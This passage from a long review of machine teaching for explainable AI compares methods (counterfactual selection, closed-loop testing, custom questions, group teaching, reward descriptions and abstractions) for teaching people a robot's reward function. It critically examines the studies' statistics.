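If state C weren't available, the teacher should show A to P and D to Q. Swapping the two states would leave each user 0.09 worse off. If C is available, the teacher should show it to both users and doesn't need to know which is which. In this model, knowing the user helps only when no available instruction refutes every error at once. The single traffic scene that was enough for Huang and colleagues' exact learner was an instruction like state C.

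Even without state C, the advantage of knowing the user is modest. A teacher that showed everybody A and then D would bring both users to 0.69 after two instructions. Knowing the user lets the teacher show the more useful state first, or skip one for a user who holds only one of the errors.

Knowing what a person believes saves the teacher more examples when there are more separate things the person might have wrong. The navigation robot's users may be mistaken about any of five doors. If a user is wrong only about door 4, a teacher that knows this may need to give just one example there, while a teacher that doesn't may have to go through all five doors.

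State C also shows that a good instruction can be a poor quiz question. Both wrong hypotheses predict that the robot will go to the patient, so P and Q would probably give the same answer, and the teacher couldn't tell them apart. Qian and Unhelkar still use the first state of each lesson as a quiz question. This does no harm in their system, where quizzes are meant to keep users engaged.

The calculation assumes that P learns as much from state C as Bayes' rule allows. But a person who watches the robot drive past a nearby patient to reach a distant fire has to give up two beliefs at once, and may just be confused. Lee and colleagues' experiments are relevant to how much people can learn from such an example.

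### Showing people what they don't expect

Lee and colleagues' 2022 method, *counterfactual selection*, looks for the robot behaviour that differs most informatively from what the user would expect. Take the user who has seen only the delivery robot's two-step detour, and so has a lower limit on the cost of mud but no upper one. The program then does the following:

1. It samples several sets of weights from the user's estimated belief. Here, suppose the samples put the cost of mud at 2.5, 3.5, 5, 9 and 30 steps.
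2. For every demonstration it could give, it plans the route that a robot with each of these weights would take on the same map.
3. Where a sampled route differs from the real one, it adds the half-space of weights under which the real route is at least as good.
4. It calculates how much of the user's uncertainty these half-spaces would remove and shows the demonstration that removes the most.
5. It updates the user's estimated belief, draws new samples and starts again, until no demonstration would add anything.

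The true cost is three steps, so three possible demonstrations would compare as follows.

| Detour available on the map | What the robot does | Samples that predict otherwise | Costs still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two extra steps | Takes the detour | None | 2 or more |
| Four extra steps | Crosses the mud | 5, 9, 30 | 2 to 4 |
| Twelve extra steps | Crosses the mud | 30 | 2 to 12 |

The program chooses the four-step map because repeating the two-step map would teach the user nothing, and the twelve-step map would surprise only someone with an extreme belief about mud.

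In the experiment with 216 people described earlier, this method's gain on hard tests was only just significant (*p* = 0.048), and its loss on easy tests was clearer (*p* = 0.002). People taught this way also rewatched the demonstrations slightly more often.

The averages combine participants who were taught with and without *scaffolding*, the practice of reducing a task's difficulty at first and adding the rest in stages. For half of the participants, Lee and colleagues introduced the reward's features gradually. In the delivery task, for example, the demonstrations could cover mud and steps first, then recharging and steps, and finally all three.

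| How the program chose examples | Features in stages? | Easy tests | Hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual selection | Yes | 91% | 45% |
| Counterfactual selection | No | 75% | 42% |
| Mechanical alternatives | Yes | 88% | 35% |
| Mechanical alternatives | No | 91% | 39% |

Only the group that saw unexpected behaviour without staging did worse on easy tests. With staging, counterfactual selection did as well as any other method on easy tests and scored highest on hard ones. This fits the idea that people can learn from surprising examples if they meet one complication at a time.

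The evidence for that idea is weak. The differences between the four groups on hard tests were not significant, and neither was the overall effect of staging. The researchers also restricted the unstaged counterfactual group to somewhat less informative examples in two of the three tasks so that every group saw the same number, which may have contributed to that group's poor result. The staged version of the method also took the most mental effort, with a median rating of 3 out of 5, compared with 2 for each of the other groups.

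### Order and visual clutter

An earlier pair of experiments suggested that people don't learn most from the examples with the most information. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) started from Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), an algorithm by Brown and Niekum. SCOT converts every possible demonstration into half-spaces, discards the redundant half-spaces, and greedily adds demonstrations until they cover the rest. Two or three demonstrations were enough to teach a perfect reasoner each task.

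In the first experiment, 54 people saw either SCOT's demonstrations or the same number of less informative ones. Those taught by SCOT got 61% of the test routes right, compared with 65% for medium-information examples and 67% for low-information ones. The differences were not significant, but SCOT showed no sign of the large advantage it should have given. Participants also rated SCOT's demonstrations, which were the most informative, as the least informative.

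In pilot sessions, Narayan noticed that people tended to rate a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already thought. If that is typical, a teacher that chose examples by asking users which ones had helped would tell them what they already knew.

The second experiment, with 108 people, tested the order of the examples. The program grouped the delivery robot's 25,600 possible demonstrations by how much information they contained. Some participants saw five demonstrations that went from easy to hard, others saw the same five in reverse, and a third group saw only hard ones. The two orders gave almost identical results. On hard tests, people who had seen only hard examples did better than those who had gone from easy to hard (46% against 34%, *p* = 0.05). They did slightly worse on the other tests, but not significantly.

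Lee and colleagues suggest that people may have done best on tests that resembled their examples, as they would if they were copying those examples. They also doubt that their measure of information ordered the examples sensibly. The measure didn't account for what the learner already expected, which counterfactual selection later tried to include.

Showing the maps in tidy sequences gave the clearest benefit. Half of the participants saw these sequences, in which each map resembled the previous one and contained few objects that didn't affect the route. Two successive maps might differ only by a patch of mud that changed the robot's route. The other participants saw cluttered maps that differed more from one to the next. On hard tests, participants who saw the tidy sequences got 45% of routes right, compared with 31% for the others (*p* < 0.001). The groups did not differ on easier tests.

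This comparison was between the best and worst arrangements the program could find, so the gain over an ordinary one is probably smaller. Participants couldn't rewatch earlier demonstrations, and some mistook two nearly identical maps for the same map and thought the robot had behaved inconsistently. Participants rated the tidy sequences as more puzzling and more tiring, even though they learned more from them. In the 2022 experiment, Lee and colleagues kept the tidy maps for everyone and let them rewatch the demonstrations.

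### Showing the mistake itself

A teacher can also show the route that people wrongly expect and ask them to correct it. Narayan tried this with *erroneous examples*, a technique from mathematics teaching. To choose them, she looked for a route that made up the majority of the wrong answers Lee and colleagues' participants had given to each test. Where there was none, she grouped different routes that implied the same mistake. For instance, two routes that cross the mud in different places might both suggest a belief that the penalty for mud is smaller than the penalty for two steps.

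One group of participants explained what was wrong with these routes and corrected them. A second group predicted the routes themselves and explained their reasoning, and a control group only made predictions. The 39 participants' final scores did not differ significantly between the three groups. When 30 of them took another test 24 to 36 hours later, the control group had got slightly worse and the other two slightly better, but these differences weren't significant either. The second group improved without seeing any errors, so writing down reasons could explain the trend just as well as seeing erroneous examples.

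### Covering every manoeuvre

Huang and colleagues found a more specific fault in the greedy driving teacher by looking at the questions people got wrong. Their traffic scenes fall into four classes, three of which involve a choice between two manoeuvres. When changing lanes, the car can merge ahead of or behind another car. When it comes up behind a car, it can stay there or pass. When a car is close behind it, it can move over or speed up.

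People did well on manoeuvres they had seen. If they had seen only one of the two opposite manoeuvres in a class, they tended to expect it every time, and did worse on the other than if they had seen neither.

To measure this, Huang and colleagues counted *helpful examples*. The count for a manoeuvre is the number of times the user saw it or, if they never did, minus the number of times they saw its opposite. After three examples of merging ahead and none of merging behind, the counts are 3 and −3. These counts correlated strongly with test scores (*r* = 0.83), whereas the plain number of examples had shown almost no correlation. The researchers devised the count after noticing the pattern in the same data, so the correlation would probably be weaker in a new group.

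They then changed the selection rule:

choose examples to maximise: belief in the true reward + λ × (number of manoeuvres shown)

The weight λ stays at 0 as long as some new example would noticeably raise the user's belief in the truth. Once no example would do so, λ switches to 1, and the teacher adds an example of each manoeuvre not yet shown, using the model of the user to pick a clear one. A rescue teacher would need something similar, because the robot always goes to the fire in states A, C and D, and a user who saw only those states would have no example of what it does when there is no fire.

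Huang and colleagues tested the new rule on 53 people in two groups. One group saw examples from the best user model with coverage added, and the other saw one random scene for each manoeuvre. The researchers compared both groups with 28 people who had seen eight random scenes with no guarantee of coverage.

| Method compared with random scenes | *p* |
|---|---|
| User model alone | 0.23 |
| Random scenes with coverage | 0.159 |
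| User model with coverage | 0.049 |

Only the combination did significantly better than random scenes, and only barely (*p* = 0.049). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for multiple comparisons, and this result would not be significant after a correction. They also report a marginal effect of coverage across all four groups (*p* = 0.07), but the *F* statistic they give, 1.82, corresponds to a *p* of about 0.18.

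The test may also have favoured teaching that covered every manoeuvre. Its six scenes included one for each of the six manoeuvres in the three classes with a real choice, so everyone taught with the new rule had already seen an example of each correct answer. This would have helped even someone who only remembered what the car had done in similar traffic and learned nothing about its priorities.

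## Does teaching aimed at the user's own gap work better?

How well a teaching method seems to work depends on the test used, as the six scenes in the driving study showed. Researchers mainly measure a user's understanding through predictions, rankings, regret and self-ratings, and each measure can miss a gap that another would reveal.

### Measuring understanding

Most studies ask users to predict what the agent will do. Qian and Unhelkar gave participants 20 multiple-choice questions about each robot, ten on random states and ten on states the researchers picked. An exam with only random states might be too easy, because some states can't reveal a gap, like the rescue scene in which every hypothesis predicts the right move. A correct prediction also doesn't show whether the user has worked out the robot's priorities or just remembers a similar scene.

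Ranking questions test what people know about the objective itself. Qian and colleagues had participants put a list of possible objectives in the robot's order of priority, delete the false ones and add any that were missing, such as avoiding the water. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) places explainable AI within the wider effort to align agents' objectives with people's. To check whether an agent has the right objective, a person needs to know what that objective is, and a ranking tests this more directly than predictions do. But a ranking records only the order, so a user who thinks mud is as bad as three steps would give the same ranking as one who thinks it is as bad as thirty, although they would expect very different detours.

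*Regret* measures how bad a wrong prediction is. It is the reward of the agent's best route minus the reward of the route the user predicted. The next table shows this calculation for the delivery robot, for which crossing mud is as bad as taking three steps.

| Detour available | What the robot does | Wrong prediction | Regret, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two extra steps | Takes the detour | Crosses the mud | 3 − 2 = 1 |
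| Four extra steps | Crosses the mud | Takes the detour | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Twelve extra steps | Crosses the mud | Takes the detour | 12 − 3 = 9 |

A right-or-wrong score treats the three mistakes alike. Narayan used both measures because earlier researchers had found the right-or-wrong score too coarse. Regret also has a weakness, because it measures how much worse the predicted behaviour would be for the agent, not how the mistake affects the person. If a passenger expects their car to merge behind another one and it merges ahead, the prediction might have almost no regret, but the passenger might still be frightened.

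Self-ratings are the easiest measure to collect. They show how confident users are, but a user who is sure of a false belief will report a good understanding.

Most of these studies also test people only right after the lesson, so they don't measure how much people remember later. Narayan's study is an exception, with a second test about a day after the first.

### Letting users choose the examples

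Qian and Unhelkar's system, *AI Teacher*, combines *direct instructions*, which the teacher selects, with *custom instructions*, which users request by moving the robot around the map, switching landmarks on or off, and asking what the robot would do there.

The researchers compared three methods with 24 people at Rice University, most of whom had no experience with robots. One method gave only direct instructions, another gave only custom ones, and the third let users mix the two as they liked. Everyone learned the rescue robot first, then the navigation and recycling robots, with a different method for each. The researchers varied the order of the methods so that eight people used each method with each robot. Participants had 25 instructions per robot. A direct lesson showed five consecutive steps and counted as five instructions, while a custom question counted as one.

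People who could mix direct and custom instruction predicted the robot's actions better than those who got only direct instruction. This was true for all three robots, and the gap was largest for the recycling robot, at 90% compared with 68%. Mixed instruction did about as well as custom instruction alone.

The overall differences between the methods were not statistically significant for predicting actions (*p* = 0.17) or ranking objectives (*p* = 0.22). A rough calculation from the averages and spreads for the recycling robot gives a *p* of about 0.02, but this is the largest of three gaps and would not remain significant after a standard correction for three comparisons. The design also made real differences harder to detect, because each person used a different method for each robot and the robots weren't equally difficult. Comparing one person's three scores therefore partly compares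 the robots.

Even a clear result would have been hard to interpret, because the two groups' direct lessons came from different algorithms. The direct-only group got examples from Huang and colleagues' greedy method, which had been the strongest rival in simulations. The mixed group got examples from Qian and Unhelkar's own planner. The mixed group's advantage could therefore have come from the custom questions, better lessons, or both. Giving a group the planner's lessons without custom questions would have separated these explanations.

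The number of instructions a lesson uses also matters. With 25 instructions, a user can see five short stretches of driving or ask about 25 different situations. Some steps in a lesson probably taught users little, because the robot was just driving straight. The custom group may have done well partly because it could see more situations.

Users liked having a choice. The methods differed significantly in how participants rated the learning experience (*p* = 0.049), and 92% rated custom instructions as important to their learning. Three quarters wanted both kinds of instruction, in proportions they set themselves. One participant said that "someone could run through the teacher's examples without paying attention" if they couldn't ask questions. This suggests that the scores may have another explanation, which is that choosing the next question keeps people alert, whether or not they choose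 well.

### Do users know their own gaps?

Qian and Unhelkar suggest that the custom group did well because users can identify gaps in their own knowledge better than the teacher's model can predict them. If that is right, a designer could leave out the hypothesis set and instead give users a good way to ask questions.

The Bayesian model partly supports this view. Suppose user P can ask about state B, the scene from the quiz example. P has good reason to be curious about it, because each of P's three hypotheses predicts a different action there. The next table compares P with a user who is almost certain that the robot puts patients first, using the same likelihoods as the earlier quiz calculation. The expected gain is the average drop in entropy each user should expect from hearing the answer.

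| | User P | Nearly certain user |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in "fire first" (true) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Belief in "patient first" | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Belief in "nearest task first" | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Expected gain from asking about state B | 0.94 bits | 0.13 bits |
| Belief in "fire first" after the robot goes to the fire | 0.82 | 0.27 |

P's own doubts lead them to a better example than any of the three the teacher could choose from earlier. The nearly certain user would also learn a lot from the answer, which would multiply their belief in the truth by 13. But that user expects to learn almost nothing and may never ask. A teacher that knows the robot's policy can show them the scene anyway.

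Qian and Unhelkar argue against relying on questions alone, because users can't ask about what they don't suspect. They say the teacher should first give users a general picture, which users can then refine with their own questions.

A teacher can have the same problem. People who assumed that the navigation robot always drove forwards had no reason to ask about reversing, and the teacher's candidate beliefs didn't include that mistake either. Users could still discover their mistake if a lesson chosen for another reason happened to show the robot backing up. A different kind of question might also help. Qian and Unhelkar describe a method by Hayes and Shah that tells users in which states an agent takes a given action. Someone who saw "move backward" on a list of actions could ask when the robot does that, without having to imagine the situation first.

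The study can't show whether users in the custom group knew their own gaps. The rescue map's five landmarks allow only 32 combinations, and each user had 25 questions, so a user could try most of the combinations without knowing where their beliefs were wrong. Trying most of the combinations wouldn't work in real traffic. Qian and Unhelkar planned to compare the states users asked about with those the planner chose, which would be a better test of users' self-knowledge.

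### Personalised examples after a software update

In AI Teacher, users did the personalising by choosing their own questions. PPS, which estimates beliefs from quizzes, leaves this to the teacher. Qian and colleagues tested it in person with 30 students, 15 of whom got personalised examples and 15 generic ones. Each student learned about the navigation and rescue robots in the following way:

1. Everyone saw the same six examples of the robot's original policy and then took three quizzes of four questions.
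2. The researchers announced that a software update might have changed the robot's behaviour.
3. The student saw three examples of the new policy, took two quizzes of three questions, and saw three more examples.
4. The student answered questions about the new policy.

The update gave everyone a realistic source of error, since people who have learned how a robot behaves may keep expecting the old behaviour after it changes. Both groups took the quizzes, and neither was told the correct answers. The program used participants' answers only to choose examples for the personalised group. This is a good control because extra practice with questions can't explain a difference between the groups.

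The final test included prediction, ranking and teamwork questions. In the teamwork questions, participants chose what they would do while working alongside the robot, so they had to predict its action and then work out a useful one of their own. This is closer to the purpose of the teaching than prediction alone.

| Average score for ranking objectives | Generic examples | Personalised examples |
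|---|---|---|
| Navigation robot | 70.8% | 86.2% |
| Rescue robot | 76.9% | 88.5% |

The personalised group also scored higher on questions about actions. Qian and colleagues call the improvement in ranking "significant", but they don't name a statistical test or give a *p*-value. They don't describe the improvement on the action questions as significant.

They also don't report how much the ranking scores varied. With 15 people per group, the navigation difference would be significant only if the standard deviation were below about 21 percentage points, and the rescue difference only if it were below about 15. In the AI Teacher study, which used a similar ranking question, the standard deviation was 1.67 points out of 5, or 33 percentage points. If scores varied that much here, neither difference would be significant on its own. The averages are also slightly puzzling. If each objective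 was worth one point, they would be possible for groups of 13 but not 15. The researchers may have left out some scores or used a finer scoring scheme.

The gain, if real, may not have come from estimating each student's beliefs. All the students had just learned the old policy from the same six examples, so a teacher could have skipped the quizzes, assumed that everyone still believed that policy, and chosen examples to correct it. The generic teacher didn't estimate beliefs at all, so the study compared individual estimates with no estimate. Adding a group whose teacher assumed the old policy would have shown how much the quizzes contributed.

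The size of the 15-point navigation gain is another reason for caution. In the earlier online study, PPS identified the assigned navigation policy or a near match for only 14 of 33 people. If its estimates for the students were no better, accurate knowledge of their beliefs can't fully explain the gain. PPS probably estimated the students' beliefs more accurately, though, because they had watched the old policy in action, while the online participants had only read a sentence about it.

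The personalised examples also started from more varied places on the map, and variety alone might help people learn. To check this, the researchers could show each student a set of examples that PPS had chosen for someone else. If those worked equally well, matching the examples to the person would not explain their effect.

### Lessons that test as they go

The students in the PPS study never found out whether their quiz answers were right, whereas in Lee and colleagues' closed-loop method every answer gets a response. Lee and colleagues suspected that the lessons in their 2022 experiment had moved on too quickly from the easier material.

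Their design draws on two ideas from education research. One is the *zone of proximal development*, which holds that material should be slightly beyond what a student can already manage. The other is the *testing effect*, the finding that students learn more when they spend part of the lesson answering questions. The method has five steps:

1. **Lesson.** The teacher shows a few examples about one part of the reward, each of which adds a single constraint. A lesson on mud might use the two detour examples described earlier, one for the lower limit on its cost and one for the upper limit.
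2. **Diagnostic test.** The user predicts the robot's route on a new map. The map looks different from the examples and has more objects that don't matter.
3. **Feedback.** If the route is right, the next lesson begins. If it is wrong, the program shows the correct route next to the user's.
4. **Remedial example.** The program compares the two routes to find the constraint the user has missed, and shows a simple map that makes it clear. This may be a different constraint from the ones in the lesson.
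5. **Remedial test.** The user tries another cluttered map. After a second mistake, the program gives only tests and corrections until the user gets one right.

The program uses the particle filter described earlier to estimate what the user believes throughout, and it uses that estimate to choose remedial examples that should be informative to this user.

Lee and colleagues recruited 206 people online for a study with three groups. One group saw a fixed series of examples and took no tests during the lessons. The *partial loop* group also got diagnostic tests and feedback, and the *full loop* group got remedial teaching as well. The researchers excluded two people from the full loop group, one who passed every diagnostic test and so never saw any remedial teaching, and one who needed an unusually large number of attempts. That left 68 people in each group. The exclusions probably made little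 difference, since the first person was likely to score well and the second badly.

All participants learned about the delivery robot and a harder skateboard task, in which the agent can fetch a skateboard that reduces the penalty for each later move. Participants had to weigh the trip to the skateboard against the distance left to ride. They then predicted routes on six new maps for each task.

| Average regret | Delivery | Skateboard | Both tasks |
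|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed examples | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Partial loop | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Full loop | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

(Lee and colleagues report the averages for both tasks, and the skateboard averages for the fixed and full loop groups. The other four figures follow from their results by arithmetic and may be off by a few hundredths.)

Regret was 43% lower with the full loop than with fixed examples (*p* = 0.027), mostly because of the skateboard task (*p* = 0.014 for that task alone). The delivery task was easy, so there was little left to improve even with fixed examples. This is the clearest positive result of the three studies, though the effect is modest. By a rough calculation, the teaching method accounts for 3.5% of the variation between participants.

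Based on the same numbers, researchers would need roughly 80 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as big as the one between the full loop and fixed examples. The PPS study had 15, and Narayan's groups had 12 to 14. Narayan estimates that her design needed at least 20 per group, and possibly 40. Non-significant results from studies this small are weak evidence that a method doesn't work.

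### Practice, feedback or a better model of the user

Lee and colleagues matched the groups on the median number of examples and tests (11 for the delivery task and 22 for the skateboard task), so the full loop group didn't simply get more material. But the fixed group didn't have to predict a route until the final test, while the others had already practised that kind of question and learned from their mistakes.

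Tests and feedback may account for most of the gain. The partial loop group had 0.13 less regret than the fixed examples group, and adding the remedial steps lowered regret by only another 0.05. This split is uncertain because the partial loop group didn't differ significantly from either of the others. The remedial teaching depends most on the individual user, but the study doesn't show that it helped beyond ordinary tests and corrections.

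A significant benefit from the remedial steps wouldn't have shown that the particle filter helps either. The program finds the missed constraint by comparing the user's route with the correct one, which doesn't require a record of the user's earlier beliefs. A simpler program could do the same and then show the same example to everyone who had missed that constraint. Researchers would have to compare that program with the full one to find out whether the belief model adds anything.

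Participants' ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the full loop and fixed groups (*p* = 0.41), even though their regret did. The ratings did reflect task difficulty, averaging 3.90 out of 5 on the delivery task and 3.34 on the harder skateboard task. Corrections may partly explain why the full loop group didn't rate its understanding higher, since seeing their mistakes could lower people's confidence while improving their knowledge. A company that judged its training by customer ratings would have seen no benefit from the full loop.

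People also disliked getting corrections without further teaching. In the skateboard task, the partial loop group rated usability at 2.64 out of 5, compared with 3.21 for the fixed group (*p* = 0.006). Several people in the partial loop group asked for more examples to clear up their confusion. Custom questions would have let them request those examples. Lee and colleagues suggest that their program could supply the direct instructions in a mixed system like Qian and Unhelkar's. The program's tests would find mistakes that users don't suspect, and users could ask about anything that still confused them.

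### Teaching a group

Personalised teaching is more complicated when several people have to learn from the same examples. In *Adaptive group machine teaching for human group inverse reinforcement learning*, Jayaraman, Steinfeld and colleagues give the example of volunteers and professionals building shelters after an earthquake with the help of a robot that fetches supplies. The robot has trouble crossing rubble and sometimes prefers to recharge. There is little time to teach everyone about it, and some people will learn faster than others.

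The teacher could aim its examples at the member who knows least or at the one who knows most. Jayaraman and colleagues also propose two ways of combining the members' beliefs into one. *Common belief* is what everyone on the team believes, and *joint belief* is what at least one member believes. Both use a particle filter. After a test, the program scores how well each possible belief fits each member's answer. It multiplies the members' scores for common belief and takes the highest score for joint belief.

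Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the program considers two beliefs about rubble equally likely before the test. Two members then answer correctly and one doesn't.

| What a member might believe | Fit with each correct answer | Fit with the wrong answer | Common (product) | Joint (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubble is as bad as three steps (true) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Rubble is as bad as one step | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

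After rescaling, the common belief gives the truth a probability of 0.67, while the joint belief gives it 0.5. The product is the same as if one person had answered three questions and got two right, so "common belief" is closer to a majority view than to something everyone believes. When the members' answers leave no overlap, the program drops the answers that conflict with the majority. The joint belief still includes the minority's mistake, so the teacher considers a wider range of expectations when it looks for an informative example.

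Jayaraman, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Robot Minds*, compared these four strategies with teaching each person separately. They simulated 300 teams of three, made up of novices, proficient learners or both. The simulated novices put about 70% of their probability on weights that fitted an example, and the proficient learners about 81%. The researchers estimated these figures from real participants in a closed-loop study. A team moved on to the next topic only when all three members had learned the current one.

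Group teaching took an average of 7.67 rounds, each consisting of examples, tests and feedback. Teaching the three members one after another took 17.13 rounds in total. The researchers measured knowledge as the share of a learner's probability on weights that produce the robot's actual policy. The difference in knowledge between group teaching (0.64) and separate teaching (0.59) was not significant.

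Group teaching therefore saves the teacher's time but not the learners'. Taught separately, each member would need an average of about 5.7 rounds (17.13 divided by 3) instead of 7.67. If the teacher is a program and everyone has a phone, all three could learn separately at the same time and finish sooner. Group teaching makes more sense when the team has only one robot and has to watch it together.

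The teacher's choice among the four group strategies had no significant effect on average, either on the number of rounds (*p* = 0.74) or on final knowledge (*p* = 0.16). But teams of novices learned more when the teacher aimed at one individual's belief, while teams of proficient learners did better with common or joint belief. Mixed teams showed no significant difference. Jayaraman and colleagues conclude that the teacher should estimate how well people are learning during teaching and adjust its strategy accordingly.

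These results come from one simulated task with no human learners. The simulated team members never talk to each other. In a real team, someone who understood why the robot went round the rubble could explain it to the others.

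## Why not simply tell the user what the agent is after?

The delivery robot's objective can be stated in one sentence: crossing a mud patch is as bad as taking three extra steps, and recharging is worth three and a half steps. The two detour examples described earlier take longer to watch and show only that crossing mud is as bad as taking between two and four extra steps. When users can count the features, as they can with steps and mud patches, it's hard to see why a teacher that has the true weights should make users guess them.

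The simulated car in Huang and colleagues' study is a harder case. A passenger who read its five reward weights would see −64 for closeness to the other car and nothing lower than −1 for the rest, and would probably conclude that the car stays as far from traffic as it can. The list would mislead most people, even though it is accurate and complete, because it doesn't show that closeness is measured on a different scale from the other features.

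### Naming the feature

Lessons based on examples usually already rely on telling users something, because their designers either tell users which features matter or assume they know. Without that knowledge, someone who watches a robot go round a yellow square has to work out that the colour matters before they can judge how much.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, used a real robot arm to test the value of naming a feature. The roles were reversed, with people teaching the robot. Twelve participants showed the arm how to carry a mug across a table while keeping it upright, low, and away from a laptop and from people. The robot's earlier training had neglected one of these four aims, and it asked each participant for new demonstrations in three ways: without comment, after performing the task so that the participant could see the fault, and by naming the feature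 it was uncertain about.

| What the robot did before asking | Change in the reward of its later behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 |
| Performed the task | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 |

Naming the feature was significantly better than either alternative (*p* < 0.001), while performing the task was no better than doing nothing (*p* = 0.966). The changes are small on a scale where a difference of 1 would span the whole range of rewards. The robot always named the right feature, and the learning program gave that feature more weight when it processed the new demonstrations, so better teaching may not explain all of the gain. Participants also saw only one performance, which was not chosen to make the fault obvious. Still, the result fits the idea that people can watch a robot behave badly without noticing which of its priorities is wrong.

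Telling people the agent's objective doesn't guarantee that they take it in. Lage and colleagues found that some participants still thought position mattered after reading that only tile colour did.

### Orders and descriptions

Some sentences are useful in more situations than others. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, compared two kinds in an imaginary mushroom hunt. The roles are again reversed, with a person who knows the rewards advising an artificial agent that doesn't. An "instruction" specifies one action, such as taking the spotted red mushroom, so it doesn't help in a patch without any. A description gives the value of a feature, for instance that blue is worth −2, which the agent can apply to every blue mushroom it meets.

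Which is better depends on how many choices the listener will make alone. If the listener makes *H* choices, the first of them in a patch the speaker can see, the average value of a sentence is

(1/*H*) × (reward in this patch) + (1 − 1/*H*) × (expected reward in an unknown patch)

With *H* = 1, only the present patch counts, while with *H* = 4, unknown patches make up three quarters of the total. In simulations, orders worked best for a single choice and descriptions better over longer periods. Sumers and colleagues also had 99 participants each advise 28 tourists, and 96 of them used both orders and descriptions. They favoured orders for tourists who were visiting one patch and descriptions for those visiting more.

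An example of an agent's behaviour resembles an order, because it gives the action for one state and leaves the user to infer the rest. Someone standing behind a robot may benefit most from hearing "it's about to reverse", but someone who will work with the robot for months would gain more from a description of its priorities.

But the mushroom hunt makes descriptions look easier to use than they often are. Each choice is independent of the others, so a listener who knows the rewards can add them up and pick the best mushroom. A robot's user must also work out which series of moves a reward leads to. Sumers and colleagues accept that such tasks would require a model of planning.

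### How much of the reward to state

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) sorts explanations into those that present the reward's features and those that present behaviour. The table applies these categories to the simulated car.

| Explanation | What a passenger would get | What the passenger must still work out |
|---|---|---|
| All features and weights | The five numbers | How the numbers lead to a path |
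| Some of the features | The two or three that matter most | The effect of the others |
| Abstraction | Broader headings, such as safety, comfort and progress | What each heading contains |
| Demonstrations | The car's best or worst path through a scene | Which features explain it |
| Policy summary | Clips of the scenes where a wrong choice would be worst | Which features explain them |
| Reward decomposition | How much each feature contributes to the value of merging ahead or behind | What happens in other scenes |

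Researchers expected that explaining the reward's features would work better in simple tasks and that showing the agent's behaviour would work better in complex ones. A person can't think about many features at once, and features an agent has learned for itself may mean nothing to a human. Even someone who understands the weight on every feature may be unable to turn those weights into a plan.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) then compared a broad range of explanations in experiments with people. Rewards with more features were harder to understand and raised participants' workload. But stating the reward directly was effective however many features there were, so explaining it through behaviour didn't have the expected advantage in complex tasks, at least where the complexity came from the number of features.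 Full or nearly full information was associated with higher workload. Abstractions were the next most effective explanation, and with complex rewards they were associated with lower workload and better ratings.

The choice of test could favour direct statements of the objective. Two of the four tests that Sanneman and Shah proposed in 2021 cover features and their importance, and a person who has just read the weights can pass those from memory. Sanneman later found that agreement between a person and an agent has two separate components, one for features and weights and one for the policies that follow from them. A user could therefore do well on the first and badly on the second. She also warns in her thesis that an abstraction has to suit the task and the person using it.

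### Measuring what an abstraction leaves out

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) quantify this trade-off in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*. They describe an abstraction by its *complexity*, the number of bits it conveys about the original features, and its *distortion*, the average squared error of the best reward predictions a person could make from it. Suppose a map has four equally common squares worth 1, 0.8, −0.8 and −1 (invented values), and the teacher colours them to show these values.

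| Colouring | Complexity | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| One colour for all four | 0 bits | 0.82 |
| One colour for the good squares, one for the bad | 1 bit | 0.01 |
| One colour for 1 and −1, another for 0.8 and −0.8 | 1 bit | 0.82 |
| Four colours | 2 bits | 0 |

The second colouring removes almost all the error with half the information of the full list. The third conveys just as much information but is useless for predicting rewards.

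In two online experiments, participants saw heat maps that divided either a five-by-five grid or a colour chart into one to eight regions. Some maps grouped things by reward, and others by something unhelpful, such as their column. Participants then ranked features by importance, planned the best route through a grid, and rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. After exclusions, each experiment had 45 participants. In the results below, a correlation of −1 or 1 would mean that two quantities were perfectly related.

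| Task | Distortion and ranking score | Distortion and route score | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random rewards | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid, smoothly varying rewards | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colours, smoothly varying rewards | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colours, irregular rewards | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

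When Sanneman and colleagues pooled the two kinds of reward within each experiment, the link between complexity and workload was significant in both. Better explanations reliably helped people rank the features, but didn't clearly help them plan routes in the colour task. That task required participants to read the values off one chart and apply them on another, while in the grid task the values appeared on the squares they had to cross. The researchers also note that some people found the best route in the colour task by guessing.

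Reward decomposition avoids the extra step by attaching the numbers to a particular decision. In the earlier example of state A, going to the fire was worth 9 and going to the patient 8. A decomposition might divide the 9 into 6 from the fire and 3 from the patient, and the 8 into 3 from the fire and 5 from the patient. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested bar charts of such values with 124 people who were learning about an agent in a simple strategy game. The bars significantly improved participants' understanding only when combined with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that influenced the agent.

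### A sentence in the belief model

The teacher can apply Bayes' rule to a sentence as to any other instruction, as long as the teacher has a likelihood for it. Sumers and colleagues use the strictest likelihood for their basic listener, who rules out every reward for which a description is false. A softer version gives the sentence a likelihood of 0.9 under hypotheses that make it true and 0.1 under the others.

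Suppose the teacher tells user P, "The rescue robot gives priority to fires," meaning that the fire comes before everything else. That is true only under H1. But P leans towards H2, which puts the fire after the patient but before the debris. P may assume that people come first and take the sentence to mean only that fires come before debris, which is true under H2 as well. The last column averages the two outcomes, assuming a 0.7 chance that P takes the intended meaning.

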